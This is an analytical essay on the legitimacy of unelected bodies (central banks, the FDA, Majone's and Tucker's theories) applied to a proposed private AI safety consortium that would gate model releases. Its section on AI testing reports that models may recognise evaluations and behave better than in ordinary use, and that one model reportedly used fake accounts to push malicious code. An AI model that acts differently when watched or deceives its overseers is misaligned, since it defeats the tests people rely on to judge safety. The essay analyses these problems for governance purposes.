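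The usual reply is that taking back a power may be harder than misusing it. A government can change its economic policy in an afternoon, but abolishing a central bank's independence may take a long fight in parliament. Majone's example is the European Central Bank, whose status rests on a treaty that the member states can generally amend only by unanimous agreement. The research that Gilardi reviews supports this reply, with the qualification that delegation works to the extent that somebody makes it hard to reverse. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage found that greater independence lowered inflation only in countries with relatively strong checks and balances. Susanne Lohmann found that Germany's central bank gave way to political pressure more readily when politicians could more credibly threaten its independence.

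The two American rulings of June 2026 show how much the difficulty of removing independent officials can vary. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had let Congress bar the President from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats without citing any of these grounds, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court sided with him and overruled the 1935 precedent.

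This went further than McCallum's objection. Congress had not changed its mind about the promise it made, but the President and the Court undid it. According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices expected agency heads to lose their protection, including those at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. A new federal agency that licensed AI models would probably be in the same position. Defenders of a private gatekeeper can reasonably point out that Congress may no longer be able to create an independent public one.

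The Federal Reserve did better in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), where the US Supreme Court refused to let the President remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom he accused of mortgage fraud, while her lawsuit continued. Chief Justice Roberts went back to the Revolutionary War, when Congress printed so much money that it became almost worthless. He wrote that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands", so it created a bank run by directors who answered to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton more or less saw the problem of time inconsistency in 1790, when he wanted the next national bank to be under private direction too so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

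A defender of SAFA could quote Hamilton, but the stockholders of his bank stood to lose if the currency lost its value, so they had a private interest in keeping the promise. The owners of an AI company usually gain from releasing a model. Congress, which had chartered Hamilton's bank, also let the charter lapse in 1811, and President Jackson vetoed a new charter for its successor in 1832. Both are early examples of the problem McCallum later described.

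Cook's position is not secure either. The Court ruled only on the lack of notice and a hearing, and did not decide whether the accusation would be sufficient cause. By early August, the President had renewed his attempt to fire her (ABC News, *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook*, 2026). The White House then set up a committee of three administration officials to consider the accusation, and in November she declined to appear before it (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision the President had already made.

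The exception for the Fed may also be hard to extend. Jones Day (2026) describes it as narrow and based on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. AI regulation has no such tradition. Justice Barrett saw a conflict with the other ruling and asked in her dissent, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" (quoted in Talking Points Memo). Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* argues that even the Fed remains exposed to presidential threats.

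### A laboratory's promise to wait

Suppose an AI laboratory has promised not to release a model until it has fixed a dangerous fault. The laboratory would gain V = 10 by releasing the model before then. The expected harm is D = 40, but the laboratory bears only a tenth of it, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, and other people bear the rest. When the time comes, the laboratory compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 4 and breaks its promise.

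Suppose that three laboratories decide together. Each bears a tenth of the harm that any of them causes, for instance because an accident turns the public against the whole industry. Their combined share of the expected harm is 12, which exceeds the gain of 10, so they hold the model back. If the expected harm is only 25, their combined share is 7.5 and they release the model, although the total harm is still much larger than the gain. The table omits users' gains from a release. Its middle columns show the gain minus the share of harm that each decision-maker counts.

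| Who decides | Share of harm counted | Result at D = 40 | Result at D = 25 | Holds the model if D exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One laboratory | One tenth | +6, release | +7.5, release | 100 |
| Three laboratories together | Three tenths | −2, hold | +2.5, release | 33.3 |
| Someone who counts all the harm | All of it | −30, hold | −15, hold | 10 |

The three laboratories have a reason to agree to this if each would be worse off when all of them release. If each has a model with an expected harm of 40 and all three release, each gains 10 but bears a tenth of the harm from three models, which is 12, so each ends up with −2. If all three hold back, each gets 0. Yet whatever the others do, each is better off by 6 if it releases its own model. They can get the result they all prefer only if each can trust the others to wait, and a consortium could supply that trust. With an expected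 harm of 25, each laboratory ends up with +2.5 if all three release, so none has a reason to want the agreement, even though the rest of the public bears a harm of 52.5.

A government that can't commit to low inflation ends up worse off by its own standards, but a laboratory that breaks its promise while the others wait gains, and the harm falls on other people. The laboratory has a reason of its own to want a binding promise only if it gets something in return, such as its rivals' restraint, customers' trust or lighter regulation. Reputation may also work less well than it does for a central bank, which makes a similar decision many times. A laboratory may think that one model will decide whether it leads the industry or falls behind, and so give little weight to how a broken promise would affect its later releases.

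### What laboratories have done with their promises

The leading developers have all published rules about when they will test, protect or hold back a model. They wrote these rules themselves and can rewrite them.

When OpenAI revised its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause makes sense if a rival's release would cause the harm anyway, because keeping the requirements would then prevent very little and OpenAI would give up the gain from its own release. It also means one developer's careless release could lead a more careful developer to loosen its rules.

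In May 2025 Anthropic loosened its commitments and then kept them, all within about a week. It first narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the safeguards meant for those models, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. In February 2026 it made a much larger change, dropping the unilateral promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, made in 2023, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

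Developers have also waited when they said they would. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a downloadable model to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the model afterwards. Its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk, and released it in August. But the wait lasted only weeks, and the result was presumably the one the company wanted. Pressure from the US government caused the more serious delays to Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026.

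These few cases may make the record look worse than it is, because a company's quiet decision not to release a model rarely makes the news. A company may also revise a rule because it has learned that the rule was bad. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both cited their rivals' behaviour as a reason for making a promise conditional. That is the situation in which three laboratories would each wait if they could rely on the others to wait.

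### Which promises a consortium could make believable

A consortium could help most with the promises that laboratories make to each other. Each would know that the others faced the same tests, and an agreed penalty could discourage any from leaving. In the example, a laboratory that releases while the others wait gains 6 after bearing its share of the harm, so a penalty of more than 6 would keep it in. The penalty would have to grow with the value of the models, since Hollywood's fixed fine did not keep United Artists in the studios' system.

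The consortium would also need to include nearly everyone who could build a comparable model. If an outside developer released one with the same dangers, the members would lose sales and the public would suffer much of the harm anyway. This is a serious problem for SAFA, since its founders do not expect its first assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. A larger group of members would also bear more of the harm themselves, so they would hold back more of the models that the public would want held back. But they would have more commercial reasons to obstruct one another.

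The promise to the public is much harder. When the expected harm is between 10 and 33.3, the three laboratories in the example agree with each other but not with anyone else. A penalty for leaving doesn't help, because none of them wants to leave. They can vote to release the model, or change the standard that it failed. Under a contract between the three, each laboratory owes its obligations to the other two, who can waive them. The public isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it.

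A consortium also could not make the government's promises believable. Like an investor who has built a power station, a laboratory that has spent billions of dollars training a model may fear that officials will change the rules at the last moment, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. SAFA might persuade officials that they had less reason to intervene, but it could not stop them, because the government has not given up any of its power to SAFA.

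The founders could come closer to a believable promise to the public by turning SAFA into a real trustee. They would appoint people who count the whole harm, give them a veto and funding that the companies could not withdraw, and make the arrangement very hard to undo. In the example, this would leave the founders worse off whenever the expected harm fell between 10 and 33.3, so they would need another reason to do it. The most likely one is fear of stricter legislation. The arrangement would then depend largely on that threat, and if the threat faded, the founders would have the same reason to take the power back that McCallum saw in governments.

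## The expertise argument for drug regulators, applied to AI releases

A consortium that can't use the central bank's justification may still be able to use the drug regulator's. Politicians let the FDA decide which drugs may go on sale mainly because they lack the medical and statistical knowledge to decide themselves. By May 2026 the White House was reportedly planning to vet AI models before release, and Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, discussed the idea as an "FDA for AI". But to find out whether a new drug works, the FDA's experts also need the long procedure that the law imposes on the company.

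### How a drug gets approved

A company that has tested a new drug on animals needs the FDA's permission to try it on people. It submits its laboratory results and a plan for the trial, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An ethics board also has to approve the plan.

Human trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. Phase 3 typically involves several hundred to about 3,000 people, according to the FDA, and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers assign patients to a treatment at random, and usually neither the patients nor their doctors know which one they are getting, so their hopes can't easily affect the result. According to the University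 of Florida's Biotility programme, the agency has traditionally expected two large controlled trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

The company then applies for approval and must hand over reports on all its studies. The agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is, the decision takes another 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA. A medical officer and a statistician go through the clinical data, and a pharmacologist goes through the animal studies. ComplianceOnline's *New Drug Application* says a medical reviewer may disagree with the company about which patients to count and rerun the analysis, or check a group of patients that the company never analysed separately. Inspectors also visit the factory.

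The agency calls an advisory committee of outside experts for difficult cases. According to the FDA's *The New Drug Approval Process*, these include drugs that may have a major effect on treatment and drugs with major safety concerns. The committee usually meets in public, questions the company and the agency's reviewers, and votes, but the agency doesn't have to follow its advice.

Finally, the FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a letter explaining what is wrong. The company can fix the problem and try again, or ask for a hearing and then go to court. These rights have some force. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the commissioner's rejection of an application because there had been no hearing. The commissioner had thought the company's studies so inadequate that there was nothing to discuss.

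The agency keeps monitoring a drug after it goes on sale because trials miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is only about a one-in-four chance of seeing even one death among 3,000 people who take it. Companies must report serious side effects, and the agency can demand more studies, change the label or withdraw its approval.

### Why people accepted the veto

The FDA did not always have so much power. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. But an application took effect automatically if the agency didn't object in time, and the agency couldn't refuse a drug for being ineffective. The U.S. Supreme Court described an example in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). The maker of a drug called Lutrexin had submitted weak evidence that it worked. The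 FDA told the company so but let the application take effect, because the 1938 law covered only safety.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the agency's review period each time. She was still asking when doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects. In October 1962 Congress passed a much stronger law. It required companies to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug worked, and they could no longer start selling it just because the agency hadn't finished its review in time.

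OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would give CAISI, the government's AI testing office, less power than the FDA had even in 1938. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and that a developer could release its model if the office missed its deadline.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power came mainly from its reputation. He divides reputation into four parts, which *Drug Kingpin*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists as performative (whether the agency got its decisions right), technical (whether it has the skill to do so), procedural (whether it followed proper procedure) and moral (whether it cares about those affected and resists improper influence).

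The FDA and its allies also worked on that reputation. According to a former FDA employee's review of the book in Asterisk, Kelsey became famous through a July 1962 newspaper story that Senate subcommittee staff had leaked to help pass the new law. Still, the story worked because Kelsey had been right. The agency then used its new powers to define what drug companies had to prove and how, which Carpenter calls "conceptual power". It wrote the three phases into its rules and made randomised trials routine.

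Trust in the agency later fell. Asterisk cites polling in which the share of Americans who thought it did a good or excellent job of ensuring drugs were safe and effective dropped from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006. Between those polls, the agency was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. Critics already suspected that the fees drug companies paid for faster reviews had made the agency too friendly to the companies.

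Carpenter explains why people accepted the FDA's veto, which is a different question from whether they should have. His account suggests that SAFA's founders could quickly persuade people of its technical skill by hiring respected researchers, but SAFA would still lack the record of correct decisions that did much to make people accept the FDA's veto.

### From knowing better to deciding

The argument for letting experts decide runs roughly as follows.

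1. Whether a product is safe enough to release is a technical question.
2. Experts answer it better than politicians or voters do.
3. Outsiders can recognise who the competent experts are.
4. So those experts may decide for everyone.

Without some way for outsiders to recognise competence, anyone could claim the power to decide by claiming to be an expert.

The philosopher David Estlund thinks the conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer from this that they may rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. A patient, for example, can refuse an operation even when the doctor knows it is needed.

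Estlund holds that authority over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view among them. Reasonable people can object to almost any proposed group of experts, because whatever made its members knowledgeable may also have given them biases that nobody has noticed. He was thinking mainly of proposals to give educated people more political power, but the worry applies easily to AI researchers, since people who think building frontier models is a terrible idea are unlikely to spend ten years learning how to do it.

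The FDA's defenders reply, with good reason, that its experts answer to Congress. Congress decided that nobody may sell a new drug without showing that it is safe and effective, and gave the agency the job of judging the evidence. This reply works only to the extent that Congress settled what matters. No drug is completely harmless, so the FDA's reviewers have to judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and they have considerable freedom in weighing them. But Congress can change the law if it dislikes how they do it.

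A private consortium can't make the same reply, because no legislature has told it how much risk the public is willing to bear. Its experts would have to decide that themselves as well as measure the risk.

Estlund allows for some authority that nobody has granted. After a plane crash, a flight attendant trying to help the injured can order an unhurt passenger to assist, because refusing would be wrong. A consortium might claim similar authority if a model posed an immediate danger and no government was acting. But the attendant is in charge only until the rescue services arrive. Routine decisions about every new model would be hard to justify this way.

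### Aducanumab

The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a hard case for anyone who defends the agency on grounds of expertise. Its maker, Biogen, ran two phase 3 trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. With later data included, patients on the high dose in one trial declined 22 per cent more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

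In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial of aducanumab as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no and one was uncertain. The agency's own statistical reviewer also opposed approval, while its neurology office was much more favourable. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug on a different ground. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged that this was "reasonably likely" to help patients. It had told the committee that it was not relying on amyloid in this way, and three members resigned after the approval.

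The premise that experts answer such questions better doesn't help much when the experts disagree. The disagreement was partly about statistics and partly about how much evidence to require when patients are desperate and have no good alternative, and a statistician has no special authority on the second question. The FDA had also worked unusually closely with Biogen. In 2022 congressional investigators called the process "rife with irregularities" and counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the two staffs in one year.

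However, outsiders could see much of what went wrong. The committee had voted in public, and the agency published the statistician's objections. European regulators declined to approve the drug, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. SAFA's defenders can fairly say that public experts make bad decisions too, but they should explain who would find out about a bad decision by SAFA and be able to act on it.

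### What a test has to achieve

The quality of a test can decide whether a gatekeeper should release a model at all. Suppose that a release brings benefits worth 100 if the model is safe and costs 2,900 if it is dangerous. If the chance of danger is p, the expected gain from a release is

100(1 − p) − 2,900p = 100 − 3,000p

This is positive only if p is below one in 30. Suppose also that one in ten models of this kind is dangerous. Without a test, the gatekeeper should release none of them.

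Now the gatekeeper gets a test that wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe, and 855 of those pass. The number of dangerous models that also pass depends on how many the test detects.

| Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | Total gain from releasing every model that passed |
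| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | +27,500 |
| 40% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% | −88,500 |

The gatekeeper should release a model that passes a test only if that test catches at least about 71 per cent of dangerous models. The better test meets this threshold and the worse one does not, so the gatekeeper should hold back models that pass the worse test.

The gatekeeper also needs to know how good its test is. If it thinks its test is equally likely to be either of the two in the table, a system that passes still has a 4.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is too high. The gatekeeper would have to be about 76 per cent sure that it had the better test for that chance to be low enough.

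The result also depends on how bad the harm is, which is partly a value judgement that testing cannot settle. If the harm is set at 900 rather than 2,900, a release is justified when the chance of danger is below 10 per cent, and even the worse test is good enough.

Either test also stops 45 safe models out of 1,000 and loses the benefits they would have brought. Critics of the FDA think people forget this kind of loss. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

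### How good AI testing is in 2026

Nobody can fill in the table for real frontier models. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need many models already known to be dangerous. Some risks are easier to evaluate than others, but Khan notes that even cyberattacks and biological weapons lack agreed methods of evaluation. The risk that people lose control of AI is harder still to evaluate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but she says it is hard to tell whether they have simply trained their models to do well on those tests.

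Many tests of ability have also become too easy. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A saturated test can't show that a model lacks some dangerous ability. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

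Developers then have to rely on weaker evidence. In a February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

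Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use, which no drug can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model it tested, and that newer models behaved better. Anthropic agreed on both points, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but the two disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from models recognising the tests. If a gatekeeper's test would catch 80 per cent of dangerous models but half of them recognise it and behave well, it catches only 40 per cent.

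METR's October review of the August risk report found a similar weakness. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether models with aims their developers didn't intend might do catastrophic harm. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, a reason that weakens as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. A favourable verdict is weak evidence of safety if a more dangerous model would probably have received one too.

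The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, though it didn't remove anything. Some examples the company left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

Access before a release can be more limited. METR could use Mythos 5.1 for ten business days for its assessment, published in September. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The FDA's reviewers get 6 to 10 months, but a review that long would be hard to apply to AI because a model might be out of date by the end.

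In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), which made a deeper review possible. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR also said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so outsiders can't check the part of the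 assessment that depended most on judgement.

The FDA protects some of drug companies' secrets, but the law requires the companies to submit large amounts of internal documentation, which the agency reworks for public release, as the AI Now Institute notes. An AI developer usually decides for itself what to show, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Even without a veto, SAFA could improve on this if its founders signed a contract that gave its testers the same access to every member's models.

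### The experts inside the laboratories

The best argument for a consortium is that the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. The Council on Foreign Relations piece calls people who can test these models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and says that they increasingly work in the private sector. Khan says a good evaluation needs model access, up-to-date methods and the developers' own talent, all of which the government lacks. A public agency without them might do worse than the laboratories' own experts. In the example, an impartial official with the 40 per cent test should release nothing, while a consortium with the 80 per cent test could safely release most models.

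This holds only if the consortium acts on what it finds. If it dismissed the results for half of the dangerous models its better test caught, it would stop only 40 per cent of all dangerous models. The laboratories' experts also miss things. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report of that name, points out that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of the filters it uses against chemical and biological misuse.

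A drug company also knows more about its product than the FDA does, but public officials still decide whether to approve it. The same could work for AI, where laboratory staff could help design tests and explain results without having a vote on release.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a public AI regulator would have fewer independent experts to hire. The FDA could hire university-trained pharmacologists and statisticians and borrow methods that academics had developed, but universities usually can't train or inspect a frontier model. Khan thinks the government could still acquire what it needs. With only about five frontier laboratories to cover, she thinks it might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. She also warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence by the best-informed party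 that appears before it.

The remaining premise is that outsiders can recognise competent experts. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and reasoning as they can, so that scientists elsewhere can judge their work and companies find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators. SAFA would reportedly set the qualifications for auditors. Unless it also required auditors to publish enough for others to check their work, the public would have to trust the developers about who was competent to judge them.

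## Majone's rule on what may be delegated, and its critics

Even if an AI gatekeeper had excellent tests and experts whom everybody trusted, some of its decisions might still belong to voters, because they would settle who gains and who loses. Giandomenico Majone's defence of unelected bodies excludes such decisions. He developed it in a working paper, *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), and in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998). The defence has five premises.

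1. Democracy means more than majority rule. It also protects minorities and divides power.
2. Some public tasks can leave everyone better off.
3. For those tasks, good results and fair procedure are enough to justify a body that nobody elected.
4. The task must be narrow and precisely defined.
5. Decisions that take from some people to give to others stay with elected politicians.

### What each premise adds

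Hardly anyone thinks majorities should decide everything. *On the concept of a non-electoral democracy* (Spitz, 2023) notes that constitutions in almost every democracy outside the British tradition can block laws that infringe the rights of individuals or minorities. Majone argues that societies divided by language, religion or ethnicity rely heavily on such limits. But a court that protects a minority has a different job from an agency that regulates electricity, so Majone needs his other premises to justify the agency.

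Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Majone thinks regulation can achieve this when it corrects a market failure, for example by setting safety standards for products that buyers can't check. If a policy makes nine people better off by 2 each and a tenth worse off by 5, the group gains 13 overall, but the policy is a Pareto improvement only if somebody compensates the tenth person.

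Majone holds that a parliament can give an agency some of its powers but not its legitimacy. The agency has to earn its own through its results and procedures. He also thinks an elected majority would do the agency's job worse, because it would be tempted to favour its supporters and sacrifice long-term benefits.

Results can justify an agency only if people can tell whether it has succeeded, so its task has to be narrow. The European Central Bank has one overriding goal, stable prices, which is easy to check. The European Commission has so many jobs that nobody can easily say how well it is doing overall.

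Majone leaves taxes, welfare and other redistribution to elected politicians. In a reply to the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, Majone wrote that discussion helps people find an efficient solution but can make matters worse when they are arguing about who gets what, as in Europe's endless debate over farm subsidies. Presumably somebody has to lose such an argument, and the losers will accept the outcome more readily from a government they can vote out.

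### How an independent body can answer to the public

Majone argues that an independent body can still be accountable. Politicians can write a clear objective into its statute, so that others can judge its results. They can also require it to give reasons for its decisions, which he calls the simplest and most effective way to improve accountability. Courts can then check whether the body followed its instructions, other specialists can check its technical work, and the public has something specific to debate.

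Majone used Britain in the 1990s as an example of how to get this wrong. Ministers could privately pressure the regulators of privatised utilities, yet the regulators were still hard to hold to account. English administrative law even encouraged them not to give reasons for their decisions, because that left the courts little to review. Giving politicians more control over a regulator therefore doesn't necessarily make it more accountable.

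Elected politicians also need a way to overrule the experts, since a decision may affect much more than the agency's own field. In Germany, companies can appeal to the economics minister if the Federal Cartel Office blocks their merger. The minister has to weigh the office's findings against the merger's benefits to the whole economy and get an opinion from the independent Monopoly Commission. Ministers rarely overrule the office because doing so is public and politically damaging. Majone thinks this is about right, because an agency isn't independent if it is too easy to overrule and loses legitimacy if it is too hard. In 1998 he was already worried that the European Central Bank had too little accountability.

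Majone includes the self-regulatory organisation among the forms politicians can choose for a body with delegated powers, so he doesn't exclude private organisations in principle. SAFA's founders could publish reasons and invite outside experts to check them without waiting for a law. But if SAFA operates without government oversight, as they reportedly intend, no elected official can overrule it when its decisions have serious effects elsewhere.

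### The critics

In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006), Follesdal and Hix accept that elected majorities need not control a policy that has no losers, but they don't think many policies are like that. They place policies on a scale from efficient to redistributive. Consumer safety standards and court rulings on property rights are near the efficient end, followed by interest rates and competition policy. Most market regulation is further along because some firms lose, even if it helps the economy as a whole. Spending programmes are mainly redistributive.

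Pollution is a hard case for Majone, who, according to Spitz, used it as an example of a promise that politicians can't be trusted to keep. In his example, a government passes strict rules with public support, but a year later a depression makes voters worry more about jobs. With an election coming, the government weakens the rules or cuts the inspectors' budget, and polluters conclude that they can ignore the rules. For Majone this is a reason to delegate. Yet Follesdal and Hix list factory emission standards among the policies that have losers, and workers afraid for their jobs might think the government was right to change course. The government could be responding to voters who changed their minds for a good reason.

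Majone can answer with his own 1998 paper, where he wrote that only elected politicians should resolve the conflict when an environmental measure seriously affects employment. They would have to overrule the agency openly, which is better than quietly cutting its budget. This answer saves the rule but narrows its use, because elected politicians would make the final decision wherever a policy has large side effects.

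Follesdal and Hix also object that people form their preferences partly through political argument. When rival parties propose alternatives, voters learn that there is a choice to make. Experts who give the public what it wants today don't know what it would have wanted after a contest between parties. Even a good record isn't enough, because voters can't reliably ensure that the next experts will serve them equally well.

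Follesdal and Hix criticise Moravcsik as well as Majone. Moravcsik thinks that most people don't want to spend their time on technical regulation, and that well-organised minorities can capture elections more easily than they can capture an isolated regulator. Follesdal and Hix reply that companies lobby their regulators heavily. Moravcsik's argument is even weaker for a private AI gatekeeper, because the best-organised minority would own it. Still, Follesdal and Hix concede that Majone gives good reasons for delegating food safety, and testing an AI model for a specific danger is somewhat similar.

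Martin Shapiro challenges the premise that results and procedure are enough. In *"Deliberative," "Independent" Technocracy v. Democratic Politics* (2006), he doubts that experts who deliberate among themselves can stand in for democratic politics. He worries about their discretion. Experts often have to decide before the evidence is clear, and their professional values then affect the result, as in the FDA's dispute over aducanumab. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the acceptable level of harm themselves and leaving experts to estimate whether a product exceeds it, but experts still have to decide which studies to trust.

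The economist Joseph Stiglitz doubted that central banking benefits everyone, though it is supposed to be a clear case of a task that does. In his Tinbergen lecture, *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1998), he found little evidence for raising interest rates pre-emptively and argued that a central bank must be sensitive to democratic processes. If a bank raises rates to prevent inflation that would never have come, some workers lose their jobs needlessly, while lenders may gain. *Central Banks*, a chapter on the politics of monetary policy, adds that central bankers routinely play down the far-reaching consequences of their choices.

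Defenders can reply that almost every public decision helps some people more than others. A central bank sets one interest rate for everyone without choosing who gains, and parliament can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. This argument was more convincing before the 2008 financial crisis. Since then, central banks have bought particular kinds of assets on a huge scale, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* acknowledges that such tools may have larger distributive effects than ordinary interest rate changes.

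Peter Mair, an Irish political scientist, objected to defining democracy in a way that makes voters less important. His *Ruling the Void* (2013) describes citizens and political parties drifting apart while governments move decisions out of voters' reach. Mair also thought it contradictory to try to make the EU democratic in the ordinary sense. According to Spitz, he believed that if the EU could be made democratic, it would no longer be necessary, because it existed to solve problems that electoral democracy supposedly couldn't.

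Majone could say that parties still have plenty to fight about if only a few narrow areas are delegated. But Mair worried that even if each transfer of power to experts is reasonable, together they may leave voters with very little to decide.

### Majone after the euro crisis

Majone came to share part of this worry. In his 1996 book *Regulating Europe*, he thought the EU's unelected bodies raised only minor problems of legitimacy because their tasks were limited, but he warned that doubts would grow as their role expanded. By 2005 he thought the problem had become impossible to ignore, mainly because the Commission was doing so much besides regulating. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default* (2014), he feared a complete failure of democracy at the European level.

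European institutions had begun to supervise national budgets. Eurozone governments had to submit their spending plans to the Commission and the other countries' finance ministers by 15 October, and the Commission gave its opinion before national parliaments passed the budget. Countries that had taken rescue loans had even less freedom. Majone cites reports that in 2011 a committee of the German parliament discussed Ireland's budget plans before the Irish parliament had seen them.

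Budgets determine people's taxes, pensions and welfare, so under Majone's rule elected politicians should set them. His earlier defence of the EU's bodies had depended on their tasks staying small, but those tasks had grown. He could therefore keep the rule and conclude that the EU had broken it.

Majone also suggested that EU officials regulate too much because they don't bear the costs of obeying the rules they write. A consortium of AI developers would do better in one respect, because its founders would have to obey their own standards. But if those standards also applied to smaller developers, the founders could choose requirements that were cheap for a large company and very expensive for a small one.

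Majone ended by imagining the EU as a "club of clubs", in which smaller groups of countries cooperate where their needs are similar. His examples of what a club can provide include common technical standards, so a defender of SAFA might find the idea attractive. But a club's members are supposed to pay for something they can keep to themselves. If a club of developers wrongly decides that a model is safe, many of the people harmed will be outside it.

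### Paul Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, proposed a more detailed set of limits. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, starts by rejecting the idea that expertise is a sufficient reason to delegate. Experts can publish their advice and let politicians decide. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that the best reason to insulate experts from politics is the need for a credible commitment. But almost every part of government has trouble keeping promises, so he needs further tests to avoid handing nearly everything to experts. The main ones, which Money and Banking reprints from his book, are these:

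- Legislators can specify the goal clearly enough for others to monitor whether the body achieves it.
- The public's preferences about the goal are reasonably stable, and the problem imposes a major cost on society.
- Politicians would have trouble committing themselves to a settled policy.
- People can be confident that the body's instruments will work, and there are experts outside it who can judge.
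- The body won't have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power much.

He also requires a legislature able to supervise the body, and a society that can reward its officials with esteem, so that they care about doing the job well.

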